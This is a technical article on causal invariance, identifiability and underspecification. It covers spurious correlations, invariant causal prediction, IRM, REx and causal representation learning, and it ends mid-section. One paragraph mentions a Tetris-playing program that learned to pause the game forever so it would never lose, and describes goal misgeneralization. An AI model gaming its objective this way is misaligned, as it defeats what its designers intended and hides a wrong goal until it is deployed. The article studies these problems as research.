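# Causal Invariance, Identifiability and What Training Can Fix About Off-Distribution Behaviour

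## Why training data leave a model's mechanism open

Machine-learning researchers use causal invariance and identifiability to reason about how a trained model will behave outside its training data. A relationship is causally invariant when it stays the same while other parts of the system change. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and stated assumptions determine it uniquely, perhaps up to a harmless relabelling or rescaling. Researchers are interested in both because many different rules usually fit a training set equally well, and rules that agree on the training set can disagree elsewhere. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, and machine-learning papers mostly call it underspecification. Some methods try to remove it, either by training across several settings and keeping only what stays stable, or by proving that the data are sufficient to recover their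 hidden causes.

The standard illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. It goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger gave "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. The paper then measured the effect using images from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten camera locations had an error rate of 19.06% on new images from those locations and 41.04% on images from nine locations absent from training, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the surrounding scenery cannot fully explain the gap.

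*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pasture, most pictures of camels show desert, and the network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". At the 95% rate that *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses for the same case, 950 of 1,000 photographs show the animal on its usual background and 50 do not. One rule that fits all 1,000 recognizes the animal. Another uses the background and memorizes the 50 exceptions, storing their labels without learning any pattern that would carry over to new pictures. Both rules make zero errors on the training set, but the background rule labels a new cow on a beach "camel".

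Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. The two rules tie on that measure, but Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that training tends to produce the background rule, which combines a simple pattern for the majority with memorized exceptions. The best evidence comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks of increasing width on a dataset of celebrity faces, where hair colour is correlated with gender, and gave the rare groups extra weight. The narrowest network had 25.6% test error on its worst group, while networks wide enough to reach zero training error had more than 60%. When they replaced the misleading feature with noise in a synthetic version, increasing network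 size no longer raised the worst-group error.

Sagawa et al. explain this by how much each rule requires the network to memorize. Animal shapes are hard to read, so a network that relies on shape will misjudge some blurry or half-hidden animals and have to memorize them. If there are more than fifty of those, the background rule requires less memorizing. Sagawa et al. prove a result of this kind only for a simple linear model. For deep networks, the explanation is plausible and fits the measurements, but is unproven. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) adds that once memorization has driven the training loss to zero, the objective no longer rewards learning the more robust pattern. You et al. looked for the memorized exceptions inside an image classifier. Deleting up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points on the rare groups and at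 most 2.15 on the common groups. But before any deletions, the network classified only 48% and 70% of the two rare groups correctly, so this is a weak test of what happens at zero training error.

An environment is a setting that produces data with its own probability distribution, such as a country, a hospital or a camera location. A spurious correlation is a link between input and label that holds in some environments and fails in others, such as the link between grass and cows. A situation is off-distribution if the training distribution contained it very rarely or not at all. A disposition is what a system would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. The two cow classifiers have identical records on the training set but different dispositions.

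New photographs from the same source would partly expose the background rule, since it would get about 5% of them wrong. If the correlation were perfect, they would not expose it at all. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to separate stars from moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the task, so no test drawn from the same distribution can show which of them a network uses. Their network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes tests that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position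 hard to exploit. All three rules fit the training data, so which one the network learned depended on its architecture. Researchers use the term inductive bias for anything that, like architecture here, steers training towards one of the rules that fit the data over another.

### Causes and interventions

To say what it would mean to learn the right rule, researchers borrow a formalism from the study of causation. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes plus some random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use one with three variables, where N(0, v) stands for Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance v:

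- X₁ ← N(0, σ²)
- Y ← X₁ + N(0, σ²)
- X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

X₁ could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of a disease and X₂ a symptom, with the task being to predict Y. An intervention changes one variable's equation and leaves the others as they were. For example, giving every patient a drug that suppresses the symptom changes only the equation for X₂. The equations are modular in the sense described in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), meaning that the conditional distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same under every intervention that leaves Y's own equation unchanged. If environments differ only by such interventions, a predictor built on the direct causes of Y carries over to all of them.

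ERM does not find the predictor that uses X₁ alone here. With σ² = 10, the best linear prediction from both inputs is about 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. More data from this environment would not change this, because the symptom, X₂, predicts the target better than X₁ does. With σ² = 20, the weights shift to 0.05 and 0.95. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, ERM's predictor is off by roughly 900,000, while the one that uses only X₁ is as accurate as before.

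The failure in the three-variable case differs from the cow classifier's, although papers often conflate them. In the three-variable case, the causal rule predicts less well than another rule on the training distribution, so the training objective favours the wrong rule. In the cow case, the animal's shape is enough to label every picture, so the right rule does as well as any other in training, but training fails to single it out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the first kind a structural failure and reserve "underspecified" for the second. They aim to show how common underspecification is.

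### The same recipe, run many times

Their introductory example is a model of an epidemic. In a standard model of contagion, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore identify this difference but not β or D individually. Pairs of values that fit the early counts equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point.

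Nobody can write down the set of equally good solutions for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They reran a training pipeline and changed only the random seed, which controls things like the initial weights and the order of the data. They checked that the resulting models scored similarly on held-out data, then stress-tested them under conditions that matter in use.

In the vision experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary test set did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings,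 the spread in accuracy was only about 0.2 points, but two copies picked at random gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 16% on the ordinary test set.

The language case used BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. The team pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). The stress test asked whether a model rates "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", across many professions. The gap between the two ratings correlated only loosely with the real share of women in each profession in some models (0.3), and strongly in others (0.7). Accuracy on the main task gave almost no indication of how strong this correlation was. A model evidently did not need the stereotype to be accurate,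 and how much of it a model learned depended considerably on the random seed.

These experiments show that the pipeline leaves something open, but their design understates how much. Reseeding detects ambiguity that chance resolves, but not ambiguity that the architecture resolves the same way every time. If fifty runs all learned the same shortcut, they would show no spread. In the ResNet case, most of the damage was shared across copies. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while the seed moved individual copies by two or three.

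The pattern also appears in newer and larger models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognizer built on a two-billion-parameter language model six times from the same starting weights. The runs differed only in their random seed, which affected the order of the data and some random masking during training. On held-out audiobook recordings, the kind used in training, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on audiobooks did worst. With an eight-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Roughly doubling the training audio and making it more varied reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect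 on gaps between demographic groups.

Work on pretraining is somewhat more reassuring. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models became more similar again, but the smaller ones did not. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites similar results for reruns of the Pythia language models, which behaved much alike apart from some outliers. Scale may well reduce the ambiguity, but the finding about rare words suggests that it does so first where data are plentiful, and training data are by definition scarce for off-distribution situations.

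### Three things one might hope to identify

"Identifying the mechanism" can refer to three targets, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. The data-generating mechanism is the process in the world that produces the data, such as the way a disease causes a symptom. The learned mechanism is the computation inside the trained model that produces its outputs. If the model is an agent, the third target is the goal it pursues.

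We can know the process that generated the training data without knowing what mechanism a model learned from it. The rules of binary addition are well known, for example, but a transformer trained to zero loss on three-digit binary numbers can fail on four-digit ones, as Lopez-Paz points out. One likely reason is that it has stored a table of sums and never learned to carry. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately produced models that relied on different mechanisms. They trained several models together on questions about images and added a penalty whenever two models responded to the same changes in the input. Three of the models gave the same answers on most training and validation questions while using different parts of the image. Geirhos and colleagues call the habit of overlooking the possibility that matching answers come from different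 strategies the "same strategy assumption". They illustrate it with a cautionary tale about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint.

An identifiability theorem typically concerns the mechanism that generated the data. Roughly, the theorem is that if the data come from a certain kind of system and the environments vary enough, only one mechanism fits. Applying this result to a trained network requires two premises that are not part of the theorem. Training must reach the solution the theorem describes, and the network must compute its outputs from the recovered structure on new inputs as well as old ones.

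Identifying a system's goal takes more than identifying the causal structure of its task. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris and learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. A perfect causal model of Tetris would not have revealed whether a player was trying to clear lines or to avoid losing. The designers could at least see the program pausing. The problem is harder when two goals lead to the same actions throughout training and to different actions only afterwards, which is known as goal misgeneralization.

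### What several environments might add

Methods in this field try to narrow down the rules a model could learn by comparing data from more than one source, or environment. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the link between cows and grass changes between the countries, while the features that make a cow recognizable stay the same, which suggests that the link to grass is spurious. The common practice of shuffling all the data together discards this evidence. If the environments are kept separate, each one can rule out candidate rules that fit the others. Methods for images have to rely mostly on this kind of evidence because nobody can draw a sensible causal graph between pixels, so *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes to approach cause and effect through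 invariance.

Memorization is an obstacle here too. A network that has memorized its exceptions makes no training errors in either country, so a method that compares training errors finds no difference between the countries. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) illustrates this with a small formal model of the cows and camels. As the number of features grows, the background alone rapidly becomes more likely to fit the whole training set. Penalties computed from training error, including that of invariant risk minimization, the best-known method of this family, may then fail to exclude the background rule.

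In the three-variable model, data from a second environment can rule out one alternative to the chain from X₁ to Y to X₂, but not another. With σ² = 10 and no other information, a backward chain from X₂ to Y to X₁ generates exactly the same data if its coefficients are chosen suitably, and so does a fork in which Y causes both of the others. Suppose we also have data with σ² = 20, and assume that noise levels may differ between environments but causal coefficients may not. The backward chain is then ruled out, because its coefficient from X₂ to Y would have to change from 0.952 to 0.976. The fork still fits, with coefficients of one half and one in both environments. Ruling it out takes an environment in which somebody sets X₁ by hand, which would change Y under the chain but not under the fork.

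## Theorems on predictors that stay the same across environments

We can predict the severity of the disease, Y, in a new hospital without working out which causal graph produced the toxin data, as long as we know which inputs keep the same relation to Y from one hospital to the next. An invariant predictor is a prediction rule that is optimal in every environment under consideration. Several methods search for one, and the theorems about them give the number of environments and the assumptions each method needs.

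### Testing every subset of inputs

Much of this work descends from a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction, which comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The procedure exploits the modularity of causal equations, which implies that the set of true causes should pass a test of stability across environments. The steps are:

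1. Take every subset of the inputs, including the empty one. Test at significance level α whether Y has the same relation to that subset in all environments, meaning the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of leftover error.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose two hospitals record exposure X₁, severity Y and symptom X₂, where Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is Y plus noise. Exposure and the symptom's noise both have variance 1 in hospital A and variance 4 in hospital B. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y is 2 in A and 5 in B. X₂ alone fails because its regression coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0.56. The two inputs together fail because the weight on X₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both hospitals. It is the only subset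 that passes, so the procedure returns X₁ as a cause.

The third step makes the procedure conservative. If the hospitals differed only in the symptom's noise, Y would have the same variance in both, so the empty subset would pass. That subset contains no inputs, so the procedure would report none. If the hospitals differed only in exposure, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} would pass, and the procedure would report X₁, the only input in both subsets.

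Peters and colleagues prove a guarantee for this. If S* is the set of true causes and Ŝ is the set that the procedure reports, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

At α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the procedure reports no false causes. If S* passes its test, everything in the intersection belongs to S*, so a false cause can be reported only if the test wrongly rejects S*, which happens with probability at most α. The procedure also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients, which hold with probability at least 1 − 2α. There is no corresponding guarantee against missing a cause. With a single environment, the procedure can identify no causes, and adding environments can only enlarge the set it can identify.

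The guarantee holds only if some set of the measured inputs has a stable relation to Y, which normally means that no unmeasured variable influences both Y and its causes. The equation for Y, including the size of its noise, must be the same in every environment. The main version of the method also assumes linear equations. The method does not require knowing which variables differ between the environments, or why, so it suits data such as the gene-knockout experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed. The activity of one gene varied much more in samples with knockouts than in samples without them, but the difference was no longer significant after they accounted for a second gene's activity. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause of the first gene's activity.

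### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction becomes impractical with many inputs. The number of subsets doubles with each one, so 20 inputs already have more than a million. It also needs inputs that could be causes in their own right, which pixels are not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features. A classifier w then makes predictions from those features. Writing Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

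minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

The goal is to find features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment, and to choose among those the features that give the lowest error. For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that the average label for given feature values is the same in every environment. The noise around that average may vary between environments, which invariant causal prediction does not allow.

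This freedom matters in the toxin model. Here s is the variance called σ² earlier, which sets both the spread of X₁ and the noise in Y. If s differs between environments, so does the noise in Y, and invariant causal prediction rejects every subset, including the correct one. IRM can still succeed, because for a representation that keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 whatever s is. For a representation that keeps both inputs unchanged, the best weights are 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1). These are 0.2 and 0.8 at s = 4 but 0.5 and 0.5 at s = 1, so no single classifier is best in both environments.

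IRM selects the most accurate stable predictor, which need not be the causal one. For the two hospitals that differ only in exposure, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are optimal in both and give half the error of X₁ alone. IRM would return those weights, and they would fail in a third hospital that treated the symptom. Invariant causal prediction would have returned X₁ from the same data.

The IRM objective is hard to optimize, because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimization problem for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier as multiplication by the number 1, so Φ(X) is itself the prediction, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

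minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The derivative indicates whether scaling all of the model's predictions slightly up or down would reduce its error in that environment. If it would, the model is not optimal there, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

For the toxin model, we can work out the penalty by hand. Take half the squared error as the loss. The rule 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ is optimal at s = 4, so its derivative there is zero. At s = 1 the derivative is 0.48, because the symptom is less informative and the predictions are too large. For a general rule a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative is

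s·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

This can be zero at two different values of s only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. With a = 0, the predictor ignores both inputs and has twice the error it has with a = 1, so a strong enough penalty leaves a predictor that uses only X₁. Two environments are enough here to identify the causal rule exactly.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models, in which the observed inputs may be mixtures of causes and effects. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of those dimensions, then invariance across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments. With 100 dimensions and a rank of 10, that means more than 100 environments. They tried to extend the result to nonlinear representations but could not find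 a suitable condition on the environments. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* states that nobody can verify invariance over unobserved environments without further assumptions.

### Making the errors equal

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler criterion, known as REx. They observe that a rule that uses an unstable feature will usually do better in some environments than in others, so they push the errors towards equality. Their preferred version, V-REx, minimizes

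β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σₑ Rₑ,

where R₁ to Rₘ are the errors in the m training environments and β sets the weight on their variance. At β = 0 this is ERM.

Another version, MM-REx, shows why the method is called risk extrapolation. Ordinary robust optimization minimizes the largest error over mixtures of the training environments, and MM-REx also allows mixtures with negative weights. If a model's errors in two environments are 1 and 3, weights of −1 and 2 give an extrapolated error of 5, which is the error the model would have if the difference between the two environments continued in the same direction. Minimizing such extrapolated errors also favours rules whose errors are equal across environments.

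Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model with stable noise, a predictor must use the causal coefficients if its error is the same when somebody sets each input by hand to three different values. Three values are enough because, for a wrong predictor, equal errors would require the chosen values to satisfy a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

If the noise in Y varies, however, V-REx can pick exactly the wrong rule. In the toxin model, the error of a·X₁ + b·X₂ is

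s·(a + b − 1)² + s·(1 − b)² + b².

This is the same for every s only if a = 0 and b = 1. So as β grows, V-REx moves towards predicting severity from the symptom alone, which always has an error of 1. The causal rule has an error of s, so V-REx penalizes it for noise that no rule could predict from causes. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations and recommend IRM for such cases. REx has an advantage when the relation between inputs and label is stable but some kinds of input are rarer in one environment than in another. IRM's constraint doesn't help a model of limited capacity there, because the best predictor from all the inputs is already invariant. REx gives more weight to the environment with the higher error.

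### What invariance costs

Suppose ERM trains on the toxin model at s = 4 and learns 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂. Its mean squared error in different situations, compared with that of the invariant rule, is:

| Situation | 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ | X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions (s = 4) | 0.80 | 4 |
| s falls to 1, symptom works as before | 0.68 | 1 |
| s falls to 1, independent noise of variance 100 replaces the symptom | 65.64 | 1 |
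| s rises to 100, symptom works as before | 4.64 | 100 |

Invariance protects against the kind of change in the third row. The error of 65.64 consists of 64 from the noise in the false symptom, 1 from the noise in Y, and 0.64 from giving X₁ too little weight. In the last row the distribution is also far from the training distribution, but the symptom still tracks the disease, and using it reduces the error from 100 to less than 5. As long as the symptom works as before, the ERM rule does better whenever s is above two thirds.

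"Robust to distribution shift" is therefore too vague a description of an invariant predictor, which is robust to changes that break the relations it leaves out but is less accurate than it could be when those relations hold. Arjovsky and colleagues judge predictors by their worst error over all permitted environments, including those where somebody sets the symptom to an arbitrarily large value. By that standard, only the invariant rule has a finite error. A hospital that expected milder changes might reasonably choose a different rule. At s = 1, the invariant rule has the lower expected error if the chance of the third row's failure is above about 0.5%. If the replacement noise had only the symptom's usual variance of 3, that chance would have to be above 11%.

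### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study when the invariant predictor solves the IRM objective. In their model, each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so none of the failures they find come from small samples.

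For linear models, if the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of environmental features, dₑ, then every useful predictor that meets IRM's constraint relies only on invariant features, apart from some degenerate cases. When E ≤ dₑ and the environments' average features are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also meets the constraint and has lower training error than the invariant predictor. Even perfect optimization of IRM's objective would then not return the invariant predictor.

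For example, suppose two background features of an animal photograph, greenness and brightness, each have noise of variance 1. In one country they average 3 and 1 for cows, and −3 and −1 for camels. In another they average 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries. A classifier that uses the sum is optimal in both, so it satisfies the constraint. In a third country, both features average 1 for cows and −1 for camels, so the sum averages only 2 for cows. No other weighted combination works in all three countries. Each new environment adds an equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and with more equations than features there is generally no solution.

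Rosenfeld and colleagues say that having more environments than environmental features is perhaps unlikely. A photograph's background can vary in many ways, and datasets rarely come from more than a few sources. They prove that without enough environments, a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and, if those features are informative enough, make fewer training errors than the optimal invariant predictor. Their requirement is still weaker than that of Arjovsky and colleagues, who need a number of environments that grows with the dimension of the raw input.

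### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting environments is the wrong way to think about nonlinear models, even though having enough of them can suffice for linear ones. In the space of environmental features, they draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of training data, large enough to hold nearly all of the cluster. They then construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs inside the balls and all the features, as ERM would, for inputs outside them.

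This predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor on almost all the training data, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. The fraction of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 100 features of unit variance and one choice of radius, it is at most about four in a million. In a new environment far enough from the training clusters, almost every input falls outside the balls. With ten training environments and the same radius, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of inputs from a new environment whose centre is 44 units from every training cluster. For scale, an input typically lies about 10 units from the centre of its own cluster. If the new environment also reverses the environmental features strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly every input.

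This is a clear case of underdetermination, because two predictors behave almost identically in training and pass the same invariance test, but would behave in opposite ways elsewhere. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that IRMv1 does not exclude it. In high dimensions it may even score better on the objective, because using all the features outside the balls slightly lowers the training error. The theorem does not show that gradient descent would find it, and a network's inductive bias might well favour a rule that applies everywhere. In that case, the good behaviour would be due to the inductive bias rather than the invariance penalty.

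Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also relies on environments that hardly overlap. The representation can in effect memorize where the training environments are. The construction would fail if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM should then do about as well as IRM. They extend all these results to REx and several related methods.

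### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

The failures so far affect the IRM principle itself. Kamath and colleagues found another failure in the step from IRM to IRMv1, which occurs in a problem with only two binary inputs. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, X₁, agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. The second, X₂, agrees with Y 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The problem simplifies Colored MNIST, a standard test, with X₁ standing for a digit's shape and X₂ for its colour.

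True IRM finds the rule that predicts 0.8 when X₁ is +1 and −0.8 when X₁ is −1. IRMv1 with a very large penalty finds a rule that depends on X₂ even more than ERM's does:

| Loss (half the squared error) | ERM | IRM | IRMv1, large penalty | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ agrees 80% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| X₂ agrees 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| X₂ agrees 10% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

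This happens because the penalty depends on only one number per environment. IRM requires the average label to match across environments at each value of the representation. IRMv1 requires only that scaling all the predictions together would not lower the loss in any training environment, which can happen when errors in opposite directions cancel. In the first training environment, the IRMv1 rule is slightly overconfident when both inputs are +1, predicting 0.956 where the average label is 0.946. It is underconfident when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, predicting 0.294 where the average label is 0.385. Weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the prediction, the two errors sum to zero. They also cancel in the second environment, where the average labels are 0.929 and 0.5. The rule fails the true IRM condition because inputs with the prediction 0.294 have an average label of 0.385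 in one environment and 0.5 in the other.

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 would choose the same rule however many environments were added, as long as X₂ agreed with Y more than 72% of the time in each. The practical damage in this example is limited, because all three trained rules make the same yes-or-no predictions and differ only in confidence. When they trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, although the theory for exact solutions predicts that it would do worse.

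They also show that exact IRM can select the worse of two invariant predictors. In their example, each of two inputs has a stable relation to the label, but the second varies more in the training environments than elsewhere, so it is more useful in training. IRM selects the predictor that uses the second input, although the one that uses the first has a lower worst-case error. The differences in loss are small, but they show that invariance alone does not determine which invariant predictor to use.

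Kamath and colleagues give a negative and a positive result on when invariance carries over to new environments. Suppose a numerical parameter, such as the strength of a correlation, determines each environment. If the data distribution changes continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough to identify what is invariant elsewhere, because the distribution can start to change in a new way outside the range observed. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, and the inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM to identify what is invariant in all of them. This is because an analytic function's behaviour on a small interval determines its behaviour everywhere. The positive result therefore depends mostly on an assumption about how the world varies, which the training data cannot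 confirm.

Real datasets also have sampling error. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, calls learning from them "doubly underspecified" because training provides only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. Correlations differ between samples even when the underlying distributions have the same correlations, so demanding exact invariance usually eliminates every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments where the exact IRMv1 constraint finds the right rule. When they changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, the only rule that satisfied the constraint was to always predict zero. The penalty weight λ must therefore be large enough to discourage unstable features but small enough to allow for noise. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

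### Why zero training error defeats the penalty

Memorization, the obstacle described earlier for the cow classifier, makes the IRMv1 penalty ineffective. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative in the penalty is the average of (Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X). If the network's output equals the label on every training example, each term in that average is zero, so the penalty is zero in every environment, however the network arrived at its outputs.

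Switching to V-REx does not solve this, because V-REx compares training errors, which have no variance when they are all zero. The exact IRM constraint also holds trivially on the training set, since no classifier can have an error below zero. The theorems above avoid the issue by assuming unlimited data, so that a model cannot reach zero error on noisy labels by memorizing them, as large neural networks often can on finite datasets.

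Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a low training error forces the penalty to be small, even if the error isn't zero. If the total training error is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the derivative changes as w changes. For example, if L is 1 and the training error is 0.001, the penalty in each environment is at most 0.002. A small penalty may therefore show only that the model fits its training data well.

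The bound also explains why similar environments are a problem for networks that memorize nothing. If cows stand on grass in 99.9% of the pictures from one country and 99.8% of those from another, the background rule has very low error in both, so its penalty is low. The penalty could be large in a country where cows stand on beaches, but the training set contains no such country. Large networks make this worse because they can reduce training error further while still relying on the background.

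Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring the derivative for each example before averaging, which lets them extrapolate the penalty across environments as REx does with errors. They report better results than existing IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. The change may help when environments are too similar, but it cannot help at exactly zero training error, where the derivative is zero for every example. It also loses a useful property of IRMv1, whose penalty for the causal rule in the toxin model is zero. The per-example penalty for that rule averages s² because it counts unpredictable noise in Y as a departure from invariance.

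### When ordinary training is already invariant

ERM sometimes finds the invariant rule without a penalty. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) analyses a version of the toxin model in which the noise in Y has variance b and the noise in the symptom has variance c. The best weights are c/(b + c) on the cause and b/(b + c) on the symptom. If c is much larger than b, the symptom adds little information about Y beyond what the cause provides, and ERM gives it almost no weight.

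Zheng and Teng conclude that large differences between environments push ERM towards invariance. In their regression experiment, b is always 1, while c takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in one dataset and every whole number from 1 to 30 in another. ERM came closer to the true rule on the second dataset. However, the weights ERM learns from the pooled data depend on the average of c, which is 2 in the first dataset and 15.5 in the second. The weight on the cause rises from 0.67 to 0.94, and thirty identical environments with c = 15.5 would also give 0.94. The experiment therefore shows that a noisier symptom brings ERM closer to the true rule, but not that variation between environments does.

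Their general theorems are weaker support. According to one, ERM's best solution is invariant if the causal relation is linear and nothing else disturbs it. This can be true in general only if the inputs contain no informative effects of the target, because ERM will use any that are there, as it does in the toxin model. They also give upper bounds on error that are supposed to improve as the environments become more different. The proofs rely on Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on error, so the upper bounds do not seem to follow.

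ERM can still produce an invariant predictor if a correlation reverses between environments. Suppose s = 4 and half of the training data come from an environment where the symptom falls as the disease gets worse, so that X₂ is −Y plus noise. In the pooled data, the two relations cancel, and ERM uses only X₁. This depends on the proportions: if 60% of the data come from the original environment, ERM gives X₂ a weight of 0.09, and at 75% the weight is 0.25. If the two environments are kept separate, a predictor trained with a strong IRMv1 penalty uses only X₁, whatever the proportions.

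## Theorems on recovering hidden causal variables

IRM can learn features from raw data such as pixels, but it is designed to find only features with a stable relation to one label. Causal representation learning has a more ambitious goal, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations.

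The usual formulation, as in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), assumes a small number of hidden variables Z₁, …, Z_d that influence one another as in a structural causal model. A fixed mixing function f turns them into the observed data X = f(Z). For pictures of balls, the hidden variables might be the balls' coordinates, and f the process that draws the picture. The goal is to recover the coordinates and the causal graph that connects them from the pictures alone.

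### Why one environment is not enough

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. The epidemic model described earlier is not identifiable, because different values of β and D can produce the same early case counts.

Hidden variables have a similar problem. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

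t₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, t₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

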